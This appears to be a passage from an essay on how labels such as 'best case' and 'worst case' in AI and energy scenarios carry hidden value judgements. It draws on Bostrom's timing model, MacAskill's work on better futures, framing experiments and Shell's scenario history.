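People who do rank extinction last can still disagree about how to rank the other outcomes. For example, they may differ on whether to count only people who already exist (a person-affecting standard) or also everyone who might exist later (an impersonal standard). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what the person-affecting standard implies for AI that far surpasses people.

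His simplest model compares launching such AI at once with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody immediately, it raises the life expectancy of existing people when:

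(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

Even a launch with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone would pass this test, since a tenth of 1,400 years is 140, which is more than the 40 years people would expect to live without it. The result depends heavily on how long people would live after a successful launch. If success brought only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

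The same figures can rank futures on a scale from 0 for extinction to 100 for an immediate, successful launch. For existing people, a world that never builds superintelligence scores about 3 (40/1,400 of the scale). So does a world that waits a century and then launches safely, because nearly everyone now alive would be dead by then. For an evaluator who counts all future generations equally, the same wait could score close to 100, since a century is a tiny part of a future that may last for millions of years. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays can be the best choice on this impersonal standard if they make extinction less likely. One reader could therefore label a scenario with a long, cautious pause "optimistic" while another ranks it barely above extinction, which both put at the bottom.

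Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself imply any policy. When he posted the paper on a forum, he added that finding the best timeline all things considered requires taking other important factors into account. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His objection is understandable, because people are more likely to repeat a result such as "97 percent" than the standard it depends on.

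The top of the ranking is also in dispute. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could survive and still lose most of the value it could have achieved. Suppose the chance of surviving this century is 80 percent, and a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would then add 2 percent of that value (0.2 × 0.1). Leaving the risk unchanged and making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. MacAskill describes these numbers as illustrative but close to his own views. The 10 percent figure is a mixed claim because it combines a prediction with a value judgement.

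In one essay in the series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth and beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that this future, which most scenario writers would call a best case, could still fall far short of ideal, for instance because it is tiny compared with a civilisation that fills a galaxy, or because its citizens mistreat digital minds. They add that theories of well-being would diverge in a very advanced society. A future full of blissful machines may be close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, but it may have lost almost everything of value if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves.

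They admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that one should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction rather than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that it might still be wrong to choose such a gamble. Some readers will see this implication as a reason to reject the view. A writer who calls the common-sense utopia "the best case" sides with those readers on a question that philosophers still dispute.

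These writers still agree a good deal about which futures are worst. None of them welcomes a future in which AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value behind. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power were the most widely supported reasons against developing advanced AI. The institute campaigns on this issue, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the academic surveys also found that most people think extinction bad. Calling such an extinction "the worst case" will mislead few readers, except those who fear vast suffering more.

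Agreement declines quickly above that point. MacAskill and Moorhouse list groups whose moral outlooks lead them to see a catastrophe in the world today: religious people see others following the wrong faith or none, environmentalists see the destruction of ecosystems, and socialists see extreme inequality. These groups would be unlikely to agree on whether a much richer version of the present was a good future. MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which extinction risk is low, many moral views can flourish and society can work out where to go next. That might attract wide support, since it postpones the disagreement. It would appeal less to an 80-year-old who accepts Bostrom's figures and has little time left to wait.

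### What the label conceals

Premise 3, that the label presents a ranking as part of the description, draws on an idea from moral philosophy. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls an attack brutal describes how it happened and also condemns it. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "right", evaluate while describing almost nothing. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam used the example of "cruel". A historian can call a ruler cruel as a statement of fact, but nobody could learn which acts count as cruel without understanding why people condemn them.

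Many scenario names are thick terms, including "collapse", "stagnation" and "takeover". Premise 3 fits them well, because a reader who agrees that a story's events amount to a collapse has accepted a judgement along with the description. If Putnam is right, writers can't always avoid this by splitting the word into a neutral part and an evaluative part. They may have to drop the word and describe what happens to output, population and government.

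"Best case" is an awkward example for the argument because it is a thin term, one that openly ranks outcomes without describing them. It does hide whose ranking it is. The label usually appears in a list beside "most likely case", which doesn't depend on an evaluator, and a reader can easily assume that "best case" doesn't either. Premise 3 is therefore more accurate if it claims only that the label presents one evaluator's ranking as if it held for everyone.

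Words that sound factual can also depend on a standard. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opposing views of AI risk, records two speakers who argue that spreading life with the help of AI reduces the risk of extinction. In their view, AI-led space missions could preserve something of humanity, such as its knowledge and DNA, even if humans on Earth died out. Others would say that humanity had already gone extinct in that future, even if they agreed with the speakers about every event.

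Scenario writers need not avoid all such words. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who introduced the term "mixed claim" in her work on the science of well-being, thinks researchers can make these claims objectively. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), she asks them to make their value assumptions explicit, check whether they are controversial, and consult the people affected. By her standard, "a good outcome from AI is likely" is a respectable claim once the speaker has said what counts as good and discussed that definition with people who might dispute it.

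A sceptic can go further and argue that no description is free of values. A team that arranges its scenarios by the speed of AI progress and the degree of international cooperation has already decided that these matter more than who owns the machines or how people treat animals. Even the IPCC's neutrally titled storylines left out poorer worlds. Dator's workshops also have a slant, because he tells participants to respond positively to the future they are in: "Love it, because you can't leave it." That helps people take an unwelcome future seriously, but it also makes every future look better than some participants have reason to think it is.

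The sceptic is right that giving scenarios neutral names doesn't make the set neutral. But choosing a subject affects readers differently from ranking the results. Someone who would have chosen other axes can still understand what would make "unemployment passes 15 percent by 2035" true and decide how bad it would be. They can't tell what "worst case" means until the writer says for whom it is worst. Writers should explain that and, if their choice of axes also reflects values, explain that choice too.

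### Values in the open

Some futurists think the search for neutral wording is misguided. Wendell Bell, a sociologist at Yale, devoted the second volume of his *Foundations of Futures Studies* (1997) to values. He argued that futurists can't help people choose among futures without judging those futures, so they should state their standards and defend them with reasons that others can test. Many value judgements rest partly on testable claims. For example, someone who says a government ought to slow AI down to protect jobs should change their mind if they learn that the policy would protect none.

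Backcasting makes the value judgement explicit because it starts from a chosen goal. A city that asks how it could reach zero emissions by 2040 makes its preference clear. Residents can dispute the goal, and those who reject it can still learn what reaching it would cost.

The best-known openly normative scenarios come from South Africa. In 1991 and 1992, as apartheid was ending, 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people met at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town, with Adam Kahane of Shell as facilitator. They built four futures around three questions. If the parties failed to negotiate a settlement, the result was "Ostrich", in which the white government buried its head in the sand. If they settled but the transition was slow and indecisive, the result was "Lame Duck". If the transition was rapid but unsustainable public spending followed, the result was "Icarus",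 after the boy in Greek myth who flew too near the sun. If the new government's policies were sustainable, the result was "Flight of the Flamingos", in which everyone rises slowly and together.

The names rank these futures by the group's preference as plainly as "best case" would. They also contain more information. "Icarus" includes a reason for the bad ending, that the government spends too much too soon, so an economist who thinks the country could afford the spending knows which claim to dispute. The participants were also identifiable, so readers could find out whose ranking it was.

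In *Elite Transition* (2000), the political economist Patrick Bond criticised the scenario exercises of those years as part of how business drew the leaders of the liberation movement towards conventional economics. A family waiting for a house might well have preferred rapid spending to slow, shared growth, despite the risk of a crash. Stating a preference openly makes this kind of criticism easier, but doesn't answer it.

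Cairns and Wright doubt that Mont Fleur did the population much lasting good. They cite South Africa's declining position in an international corruption index and its fall to 105th of 156 countries in the UN's *World Happiness Report*. These figures are weak evidence about the scenarios, because many other things affect a country over 25 years and nobody knows how South Africa would have fared without the workshops. Cairns and Wright also cite stronger evidence, a review of 23 participatory scenario projects that found evidence of effects lasting more than a year in only two.

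Bell and the Mont Fleur group accept that ranking futures requires a standard and that people's standards differ. Their remedy is to show the standard, which removes the fault described in premise 3 and leaves readers free to disagree. The Mont Fleur group wanted readers to adopt its ranking and tried to persuade them. According to premise 4, an unexplained "best case" has a similar effect without any persuasion. Philosophy can't establish that. Some readers will stop at the phrase and ask "best for whom?", and experiments are needed to find out how many do and how far the label shifts the judgement of the rest.

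## What labels do to people's judgement

A label such as "worst case" could change how likely readers think a future is, how good or bad they think it is, or what they decide to do about it. Researchers could test all three effects in one experiment by giving readers the same scenario, headed "worst case" for half of them and "Scenario B" for the rest, and asking everyone for a probability, a rating and a decision. Any difference between the two groups would then come from the label.

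Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how the labels of AI scenarios affect people's judgement. Researchers have instead varied the content of scenarios, or the names of other things, such as ground beef and bargaining games. There is direct evidence that labels change evaluations and decisions, but it comes from outside scenario research. Any effect on probability estimates is mostly inferred from studies of scenario content.

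### Good and bad news in sales forecasts

The closest work comes from sales forecasting. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. The students looked at graphs of past weekly demand for six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's demand and decided how many of each to make. One group saw only the graphs. The other two groups also read a pair of scenarios for each product, one pointing to higher demand and one to lower. These were mildly worded for one group and strongly worded for the other. The researchers had made the graphs by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

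Students without scenarios missed that figure by 16.9 units on average, those with mild scenarios by 24.3, and those with strong scenarios by 23.4. The difference between mild and strong wording was not significant. A commercial forecasting program missed the figure by 10.7. Although the students with scenarios did worse than those without, they rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

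People who extrapolate a graph tend to give too much weight to its last point, and the scenarios made this worse. In the steadier series, when the last figure was 10 units further above the average, forecasts were about 11 units higher among students without scenarios and about 15 units higher among students with them. One product's demand fell to 99 in the final week by chance, but a student who had read about a dispute with a supplier had a story that explained the fall. Goodwin and his co-authors concluded that students followed whichever scenario agreed with the last point and discounted the other. That is plausible, but the comparison group read no text. A group given a neutral product description would have shown whether any story has this effect.

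The published title calls the scenarios "optimistic and pessimistic", and the title of the accepted manuscript calls them "best-case and worst-case", as though the terms were interchangeable. The students saw neither pair of terms, because their forms used only "Scenario A" and "Scenario B". The experiment therefore shows that the content of scenarios can distort forecasts, but it didn't test what effect the labels would have had.

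A later study, *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020), did use the labels. It gave 118 people graphs for 18 products, a computer's forecast for each, and a single scenario headed either "best-case scenario" or "worst-case scenario". The scenario's outlook and the strength of its wording both affected people's forecasts. But everyone who saw "worst-case scenario" also read bad news beneath it, such as a warning of a "severe downturn starting very soon", which would presumably lower a sales forecast under any heading.

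### Best and worst cases side by side

Scenario writers often publish a best case and a worst case together, and the pairing itself affects readers' judgement. A forecast that assumes the best case should depend only on that case. If a manager asks how many phones would sell in a boom, the answer shouldn't change because the next page describes a recession.

*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming that a given scenario came true. Their best-case forecasts were higher if they had also seen a worst case, and their worst-case forecasts were lower if they had also seen a best case. They were also more confident in a forecast when they had seen both scenarios.

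If this carries over to AI, people would think a scenario about mass unemployment implies heavier job losses when they see it beside one about shared prosperity. This effect is on what people think would follow if the scenario happened, which is different from p(*s*), the chance that it happens. People's ranges for uncertain quantities are usually too narrow, so the contrast might do some good by widening them. The added confidence is harder to defend, because an opposing scenario gives no new information about what the first one implies.

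In an older experiment, *The Use of Multiple Scenarios in Sales Forecasting* (Schnaars and Topol, 1987) gave forecasters optimistic, pessimistic and "middle ground" scenarios along with past sales figures. According to the summary by Goodwin and colleagues, the scenarios also increased people's confidence in their forecasts, but did not make the forecasts more accurate. Goodwin and colleagues left a middle scenario out of their own experiment to draw attention to extreme levels of demand, and they warn that a middle scenario may get more attention than it deserves. The IPCC's writing team had a similar worry when it chose four storylines.

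Other studies disagree about whether scenarios make people more confident. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as market share after working with scenarios. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates became more confident in their forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) suggests a possible reason, which is that confidence rose in studies where researchers handed out finished scenarios and fell where participants wrote their own.

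Someone who reads a published report on the future of AI is in the first position. In *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, Goodwin and Wright (2025) find little evidence in the literature as a whole that scenarios reduce biases in forecasting. They suggest that this may be because researchers have used short scenarios that the forecasters had no part in writing. A long report would avoid the problem of shortness, but its readers would usually have had no part in writing it.

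### Pessimistic scenarios about one's own plans

People may also ignore a scenario because they don't like it. Newby-Clark and colleagues ran five experiments on how people predict when they will finish a task. In the first, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete it. They predicted when they would finish if the account came true, and then when they would actually finish.

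| Type of account | Finish if it came true | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2.4 days early | 1.5 days early |
| Realistic | 1.4 days early | 1.1 days early |
| Worst case | 0.7 days late | 1.4 days early |

The final predictions did not differ significantly. Students who had just described everything going wrong still expected to finish more than a day early, but on average the students finished almost exactly at the deadline. Their "realistic" accounts were also much like their best cases, with an average of 0.5 possible problems, compared with 0.1 in the best cases and 5.9 in the worst.

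The students had rated the worst cases as far-fetched, and perhaps ignored them for that reason. To test this, the researchers asked 98 students to write a story about completing their tax returns that was either optimistic or pessimistic, and either plausible or implausible. Plausibility affected the students' predictions only when the story was optimistic. Those who wrote a plausible optimistic story expected to file 19 days before the deadline, compared with 12 days for an implausible one. For pessimistic stories, the figures were 14 days if plausible and 16 if implausible, and the difference was not significant.

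In the last experiment, 98 other students read those stories and predicted when the writers would file. They predicted that writers of pessimistic stories would file 6 days before the deadline and writers of optimistic ones 22 days before it. Among the writers the researchers could reach, those who wrote pessimistic stories filed about 13 days early and those who wrote optimistic ones about 11 days early, so the observers had taken both kinds of story too seriously.

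The observers had also read the writers' instructions, so they knew that an experimenter had asked for a pessimistic story, but the story still shifted their predictions. This is some reason to doubt that labelling a scenario "worst case" will stop readers from treating it as a forecast, though again nobody tested different labels on the same story.

Newby-Clark and colleagues think the writers disregarded stories in which things went wrong because they wanted to finish early and believed they could overcome any obstacle. They acknowledge that the groups also differed in other ways, since the writers knew more about their own circumstances and had composed the stories that the observers only read. The tasks also had deadlines and were largely under the writers' control. In earlier studies of a presidential election and of students' job searches, where people had less control, imagining or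 explaining an unwelcome outcome did change their forecasts.

Managers sometimes react as the students did. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 works on scenarios and their effects, reports that managers may reject scenarios that identify threats they have no workable response to. An AI company's staff might likewise reject a scenario in which their own safety plan fails, while outside readers give it too much weight. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that the label "pessimistic" could have opposite effects on the two audiences.

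### Does wanting an outcome make people expect it?

The students' behaviour looks like desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. If this bias is strong, a label that makes a future more attractive should also make it seem more probable. u_i(*s*) would then influence p(*s*) in the reader's mind, even though the evidence had not changed.

*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl, 2007) combined the results of experiments that manipulated how much people wanted an outcome. The most consistent evidence that desire affects predictions came from a card game. A participant sees a deck in which, say, half the cards are marked, and learns that a marked card will win or lose them some money. People are more likely to predict that the next card will be marked if a marked card would win them money. There was much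 less evidence of an effect when researchers asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, and few experiments used anything other than games of chance.

Windschitl and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2010, after five further experiments. People in the card game often judge the odds realistically, but when they have to guess, they lean towards the outcome they prefer. Someone can think the chance is 50 percent and still guess "marked". An attractive scenario label might therefore change people's answer to "Will this happen?" while barely changing their answer to "How likely is this?" Researchers who ask only the first question could mistake a hopeful guess for a change in how likely people think the scenario is.

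Experts show a related pattern in Delphi surveys, in which a panel gives estimates over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Desirability Bias in Foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed surveys in which panellists rated each projection for both probability and desirability. Those who found a projection more desirable tended to think it more probable. The paper also proposed a way to correct the estimates afterwards.

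This is a correlation, so desire may not be the cause. An engineer who has spent ten years on self-driving lorries probably likes them and may also know better than the rest of the panel how close they are. Some panellists may have come to like a development because they had decided it was inevitable. In such cases, a correction that removes the whole correlation would remove knowledge along with bias.

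Researchers also dispute whether people are generally too optimistic about their own lives. Since the psychologist Neil Weinstein's work in 1980, studies have often asked people to compare their risk of some misfortune with the average person's. People typically answer "below average", which seems impossible for a whole group. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) argued that the method can produce this result even when nobody is biased.

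Suppose 5 people in 100 will get a disease, and all 100 know whether they will. They rate their risk from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above). The 95 who will stay healthy are right to choose a negative number. If they all choose −1 and the other five choose +3, the mean is (−95 + 15)/100 = −0.8. The group looks optimistic although everybody in it is right. Most people really do have a below-average risk of a rare misfortune, and on a scale with fixed ends the unlucky few can't choose numbers high enough to bring the mean up to zero.

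In 2016 Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and others raised similar objections to experiments in which people seemed to learn more from good news than from bad. They showed that the standard analysis could find this pattern even in rational agents. These objections do not affect the task experiments, because Newby-Clark and colleagues compared predictions with what happened. In their first experiment, two-thirds of the students finished later than they had predicted. The evidence that people are optimistic about their own deadlines is therefore much better than the evidence that they generally expect whatever they want.

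### When bad outcomes sound more likely

Desirability bias would make a "worst case" seem less likely, but research on probability words suggests that the label would make it seem more likely. Many reports use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers, and readers have to decide what those words mean.

*Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Adam Corner, 2011) reports three experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it described a more severe outcome. Earlier researchers had found it hard to isolate this effect, because severe events are often rarer than mild ones and people adjust for that. "A slight chance" of malaria may suggest a smaller number than "a slight chance" of a cold because fewer people catch malaria. Harris and Corner varied the severity of the event without changing how common it was.

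The effect could have a cause other than fear. In a 2009 paper with Hahn, they found that people gave a higher probability to a very bad event than to a more neutral one, even when the true probability was visible, provided that somebody could act on the estimate. Their explanation is that one error can do more harm than the other. An engineer who underestimates the chance that a bridge will fail does more harm than one who overestimates it by the same amount, so it makes sense to err on the high side.

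A report that calls both a slowdown in AI and an AI catastrophe "unlikely" may therefore lead readers to give the catastrophe a higher probability, even if its authors meant 10 percent each time. The severity here comes from the event, and an evaluative label could at most strengthen it. Wishful thinking lowers estimates of bad outcomes and severity raises them, so nobody can tell in advance whether the label "worst case" will raise or lower a reader's estimate. The effect may depend on whether the report gives a number and whether the reader is predicting the result of their own work.

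### Expectation and value in surveys about AI

Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany have asked people separately about the likelihood and the value of AI developments. In *What Does the Public Think About Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), 122 people rated 38 statements about what AI might do. The development they liked least was a threat to cybersecurity, which they also thought highly likely.

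A larger survey, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 statements on subjects such as medicine, art, politics and war. Participants rated each statement for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. They considered many of the developments likely but also risky and of little value. Across the 71 statements, perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96 percent of the variation in overall value, while expected likelihood was not significantly related to overall value.

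This is consistent with the Delphi result because the two come from different comparisons. Brauner and colleagues compared statements, and found that the developments people thought likely were rated no better or worse on average than those they thought unlikely. Ecken and colleagues compared people rating the same projection. Everyone might agree that AI weapons are likely and bad and that AI tutors are unlikely and good, while the people who mind AI weapons least still give them the highest probability.

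*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner et al., 2024) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts judged the AI developments in the study to be more likely, less risky, more useful and better overall than the public did. Risk counted about half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgements, and about a third as much in the experts'.

Two of these gaps matter for anyone who labels an AI scenario. If experts write a report and call widespread automation "the optimistic scenario", the average member of the public is likely to think it both less probable and less good than the experts do. The two groups would still partly disagree about how good it is even if they agreed about every risk and benefit, because they weigh them differently. The experts' higher probabilities could come from better knowledge, enthusiasm for their field, or both, and a survey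 taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

The surveys show that people can give different answers about p and u when asked for both, but not what happens when a report supplies the value judgement first. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested something closer to this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry.

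That is direct evidence that the way writers present AI's future affects how people feel about it, at least shortly after reading. But the headlines differed in content, and "concern" is an ambiguous measure. A person may become more concerned because a catastrophe now seems more likely or worse, or just because it has come to mind.

The best-known evidence that wording alone affects evaluations is about food. In 1988 Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth asked consumers to rate ground beef described as either "75% lean" or "25% fat". The two phrases are equivalent, but people rated the beef more favourably when it was called lean. The difference shrank when they tasted the meat. Readers of a scenario can't experience the future it describes, so they may rely more on the label, although a detailed story might partly substitute for experience. "Best case" is also a more obvious attempt to influence people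 than "75% lean", so some readers may resist it.

### From judgement to decision

In the sales experiment, students given scenarios also made worse production plans. Their plans would have sold about 628 or 643 units in total, compared with 665 for students without scenarios. The researchers then replaced each student's forecasts with the software's, but kept how far above or below the forecast the student had chosen to produce. This left no significant gap between the groups, so the scenarios had harmed the decisions mainly by making the forecasts worse.

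*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on workshops with experienced planners about freight transport in the United States. The participants came from transport firms, government agencies and other organisations, and were advising on real projects such as highways, rail lines and ports. They first said whether the agency should make each investment. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three or four scenarios, which they studied and discussed for a morning. In the afternoon, everyone heard about the other scenarios.

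In 55 percent of 343 judgements at a state transport department, experts changed their advice or their confidence after using a scenario. At an ocean port, they did so in 69 percent of 285 judgements. The port experts' average confidence hardly changed, from 0.811 to 0.814, but they favoured an investment more if it proved useful in the scenario they had used, and less if it did not. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways to invest.

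The study had no control group because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so some of the changes may have come from a day spent talking to colleagues. But talk alone would not obviously push each expert's advice toward their randomly assigned scenario. The scenarios came from crossing two uncertainties and did not rank the future as good or bad. The study therefore supports the claim that scenarios affect decisions, and suggests that which scenario a person studies first matters, whatever its title.

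People also choose differently when they see scenarios rather than forecasts. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Those who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that worked fairly well across the whole range of futures, largely, it seems, because they paid more attention to the worst ones. The students in the task experiments had ignored their worst cases, but they were predicting their own conduct rather than choosing a policy. Pessimistic scenarios may be more useful for making a plan robust than for correcting a prediction.

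Unlike these studies, an experiment on cooperation by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross isolated the effect of a name. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), they had people play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The rules and payments were identical for everyone, but some were told they were playing the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game". About two-thirds cooperated under the first name and about one-third under the second.

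In *Social Framing Effects*, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) investigated why. They found a similar effect with the names "Community Game" and "Stock Market Game", but it disappeared when the players moved in turn, so that the second player knew what the first had done. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, the effect should have remained. The researchers concluded that the name had changed what players expected of each other.

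This is the clearest evidence that a name alone can change a decision. The name affects people's beliefs about others more than their values. The result may not apply to most readers of an AI scenario, who are not playing a game against each other, but it is more relevant to governments and companies that watch their rivals. If a widely read report calls one future "The Race", each may expect the others to speed up and decide to do the same.

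## Shell's scenarios from 1972 to 2026

The oil company Shell has worked with scenarios for more than fifty years and has changed how it treats likelihood and preference. In 1972 its planners told managers which futures they thought likely, and in 2008 its chief executive told the public which future he preferred. Its sets for 2025 and 2026 each contain two scenarios Shell calls exploratory and one it calls normative, and Shell gives no probability for any of them.

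### From first-generation to decision scenarios

The best-known account of the early work is *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*, by Pierre Wack (1985), who ran Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981. Shell had previously planned with forecasts that looked six years ahead and assumed current trends would continue. Wack, then at Shell's French company, tried scenarios instead. Nobody knew how much natural gas France would have, or whether its government would open up an oil market that favoured national companies. He combined these two uncertainties to produce four scenarios, but they were little help because they led only to obvious, conflicting strategies.

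The scenarios that Wack calls "first-generation" put numbers on an uncertainty that everyone already knows about, such as whether oil will cost $20 or $40 a barrel in ten years. They can help planners understand a problem, but managers can't do much with them. A decision scenario is meant to change how managers think their business works. To build one, planners separate what is uncertain from what is "predetermined", meaning the consequences of events that have already happened. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can say that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week later.

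Wack's team thought that a coming squeeze on oil was predetermined in this sense. They compared the producing countries by the size of their reserves and by how much oil income each could usefully spend. They concluded that no country had both enough oil to satisfy the importers and a reason to pump it as fast as the importers needed.

### The two families of 1972

In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In family A, oil supplies were disrupted around 1975, when producing governments were due to renegotiate a price agreement. In one version private enterprise dealt with the shortage, in another governments did, and in the last nobody did and an energy crisis followed. In family B, enough energy was somehow available.

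The planners considered family A the most likely outcome. They built family B as a set of "challenge scenarios", because most of Shell still assumed that it should keep drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers. Managers could see from family B what would have to happen for those plans to make sense. One version required ten years of low economic growth, which governments were unlikely to accept while unemployment rose. In another, producers and consumers all behaved with great foresight, and Wack admits that his team couldn't rationally justify it.

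The planners dealt with desirability bias cleverly by listing the conditions that managers' hopes depended on, which let managers judge for themselves how likely each condition was. Telling managers that they were too hopeful would have invited an argument about their attitude.

The remaining version, which the planners called the "three-miracles" scenario, had the most demanding conditions. Oil companies would have to make enormous discoveries almost everywhere. Shell's exploration staff estimated that each oil province had a 30 percent chance of yielding the reserves needed by 1985, but that there was very little chance all of them would. With five independent provinces, for example, the probability would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. The world would also have to manage without any spare production capacity, which meant no wars in the Middle East, no natural disasters and no unexpected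 peaks in demand.

The other miracle was political. Producing countries would have to pump as much oil as consumers wanted, even if they couldn't spend the money and had to bank it while inflation reduced its value. Wack writes that this assumption projected the consuming countries' values onto the producers, and calls it "a kind of Western cultural imperialism". Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, later said that leaving oil in the ground would be far more profitable than depositing the proceeds. Wack writes "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way" about Iran's interest in higher prices and perhaps lower output.

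The value judgement in this case was inside a production figure, so a neutral scenario title would not have revealed it. How much oil Saudi Arabia will produce is a factual question, but to estimate it accurately a forecaster has to know how the Saudi government ranks the possible futures. Anyone who assumed a flow of oil that suited importers had used the wrong evaluator's u to estimate p. The word "miracle" also carries a slight value judgement, since it usually refers to something welcome, and the Saudis would not have welcomed this outcome.

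Many managers found the presentation interesting, but Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. In 1973 the planners therefore dropped family B and made the disruption their standard expectation. They added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to work out how much Shell would regret preparing too early. They considered both scenarios illusions, as the name made plain. The embargo came that October, about two years before the date in family A.

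Wack was describing his own success more than a decade later, so his account warrants some caution. Planners who build a scenario to discredit it might also overlook reasons to believe it. Still, managers knew which family of scenarios the planners believed in and why, without having to guess from a title. The planners labelled the scenarios with letters, which Wack later regretted because names would have conveyed what drove each one.

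### Scramble and Blueprints

By 2008 Shell was publishing glossy booklets for a wide audience. One of them, Shell (2008), described two ways the world's energy system could develop by 2050. In "Scramble", governments compete for supplies, burn much more coal and put off serious action on climate change until disasters force them to act. In "Blueprints", cities, companies and countries form coalitions, and a price on carbon dioxide spreads from Europe to the United States and China. Economies grow in both, but in 2050 the world uses 13 percent less energy in Blueprints than in Scramble. Atmospheric carbon dioxide is heading well above 550 parts per million in Scramble, while in Blueprints it can still stay below that level.

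In the foreword, the chief executive, Jeroen van der Veer, wrote that "the Blueprints' outcomes offer the best hope for a sustainable future". An article in Engineer Live, written in the company's voice, describes this as the first time Shell had expressed a preference for one of its scenarios. Another such article, *Two Energy Futures* in Project Syndicate, calls the two scenarios "equally plausible" and then explains that Shell favours one of them because of the need to manage climate risk "for our investors and our descendants". It therefore treats likelihood and desirability separately, and indicates at least roughly whose interests count in judging desirability.

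Van der Veer was more specific at a meeting recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Energy Scenarios to 2050*. He compared Shell to a street seller who could stock umbrellas for bad weather or ice cream for good. Scenarios help the company find the equivalent of chocolate bars, which people buy in any weather. Governments can choose a climate policy, unlike the weather, so there is a point in preferring one scenario to another, and van der Veer urged his American audience to adopt emissions trading. He gave two reasons for preferring Blueprints. As citizens, he and his colleagues wanted a growing economy with less carbon dioxide. He also said openly that Shell would do better in a world that relied heavily on technology and large projects. In the report's notation, he gave two values of u_i for Blueprints, one for citizens and one for his company, and both favoured it.

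"Best hope" still meant the better of the two scenarios Shell offered. The booklet mentions that scientists were already recommending a limit of 450 parts per million, and that meeting it would remain a significant challenge even in Blueprints. A reader who took 450 as the standard could reasonably have found both futures unacceptable.

The names may have made Blueprints sound better before van der Veer chose between the scenarios. "Scramble" suggests panic, and "Blueprints" suggests that competent people have drawn up a plan. "Blueprints" is also the less accurate name, because Shell describes that scenario's early years as disorderly, with "almost as much political opportunism as rational focus", and the global carbon market grows out of a patchwork of local schemes. Someone who disliked international regulation could have called the same two stories "Self-Reliance" and "Patchwork" without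 changing any events. Edward Morse, who chaired the meeting, remarked that many in the room wanted governments to leave markets alone, and that Scramble seemed closer to their kind of world.

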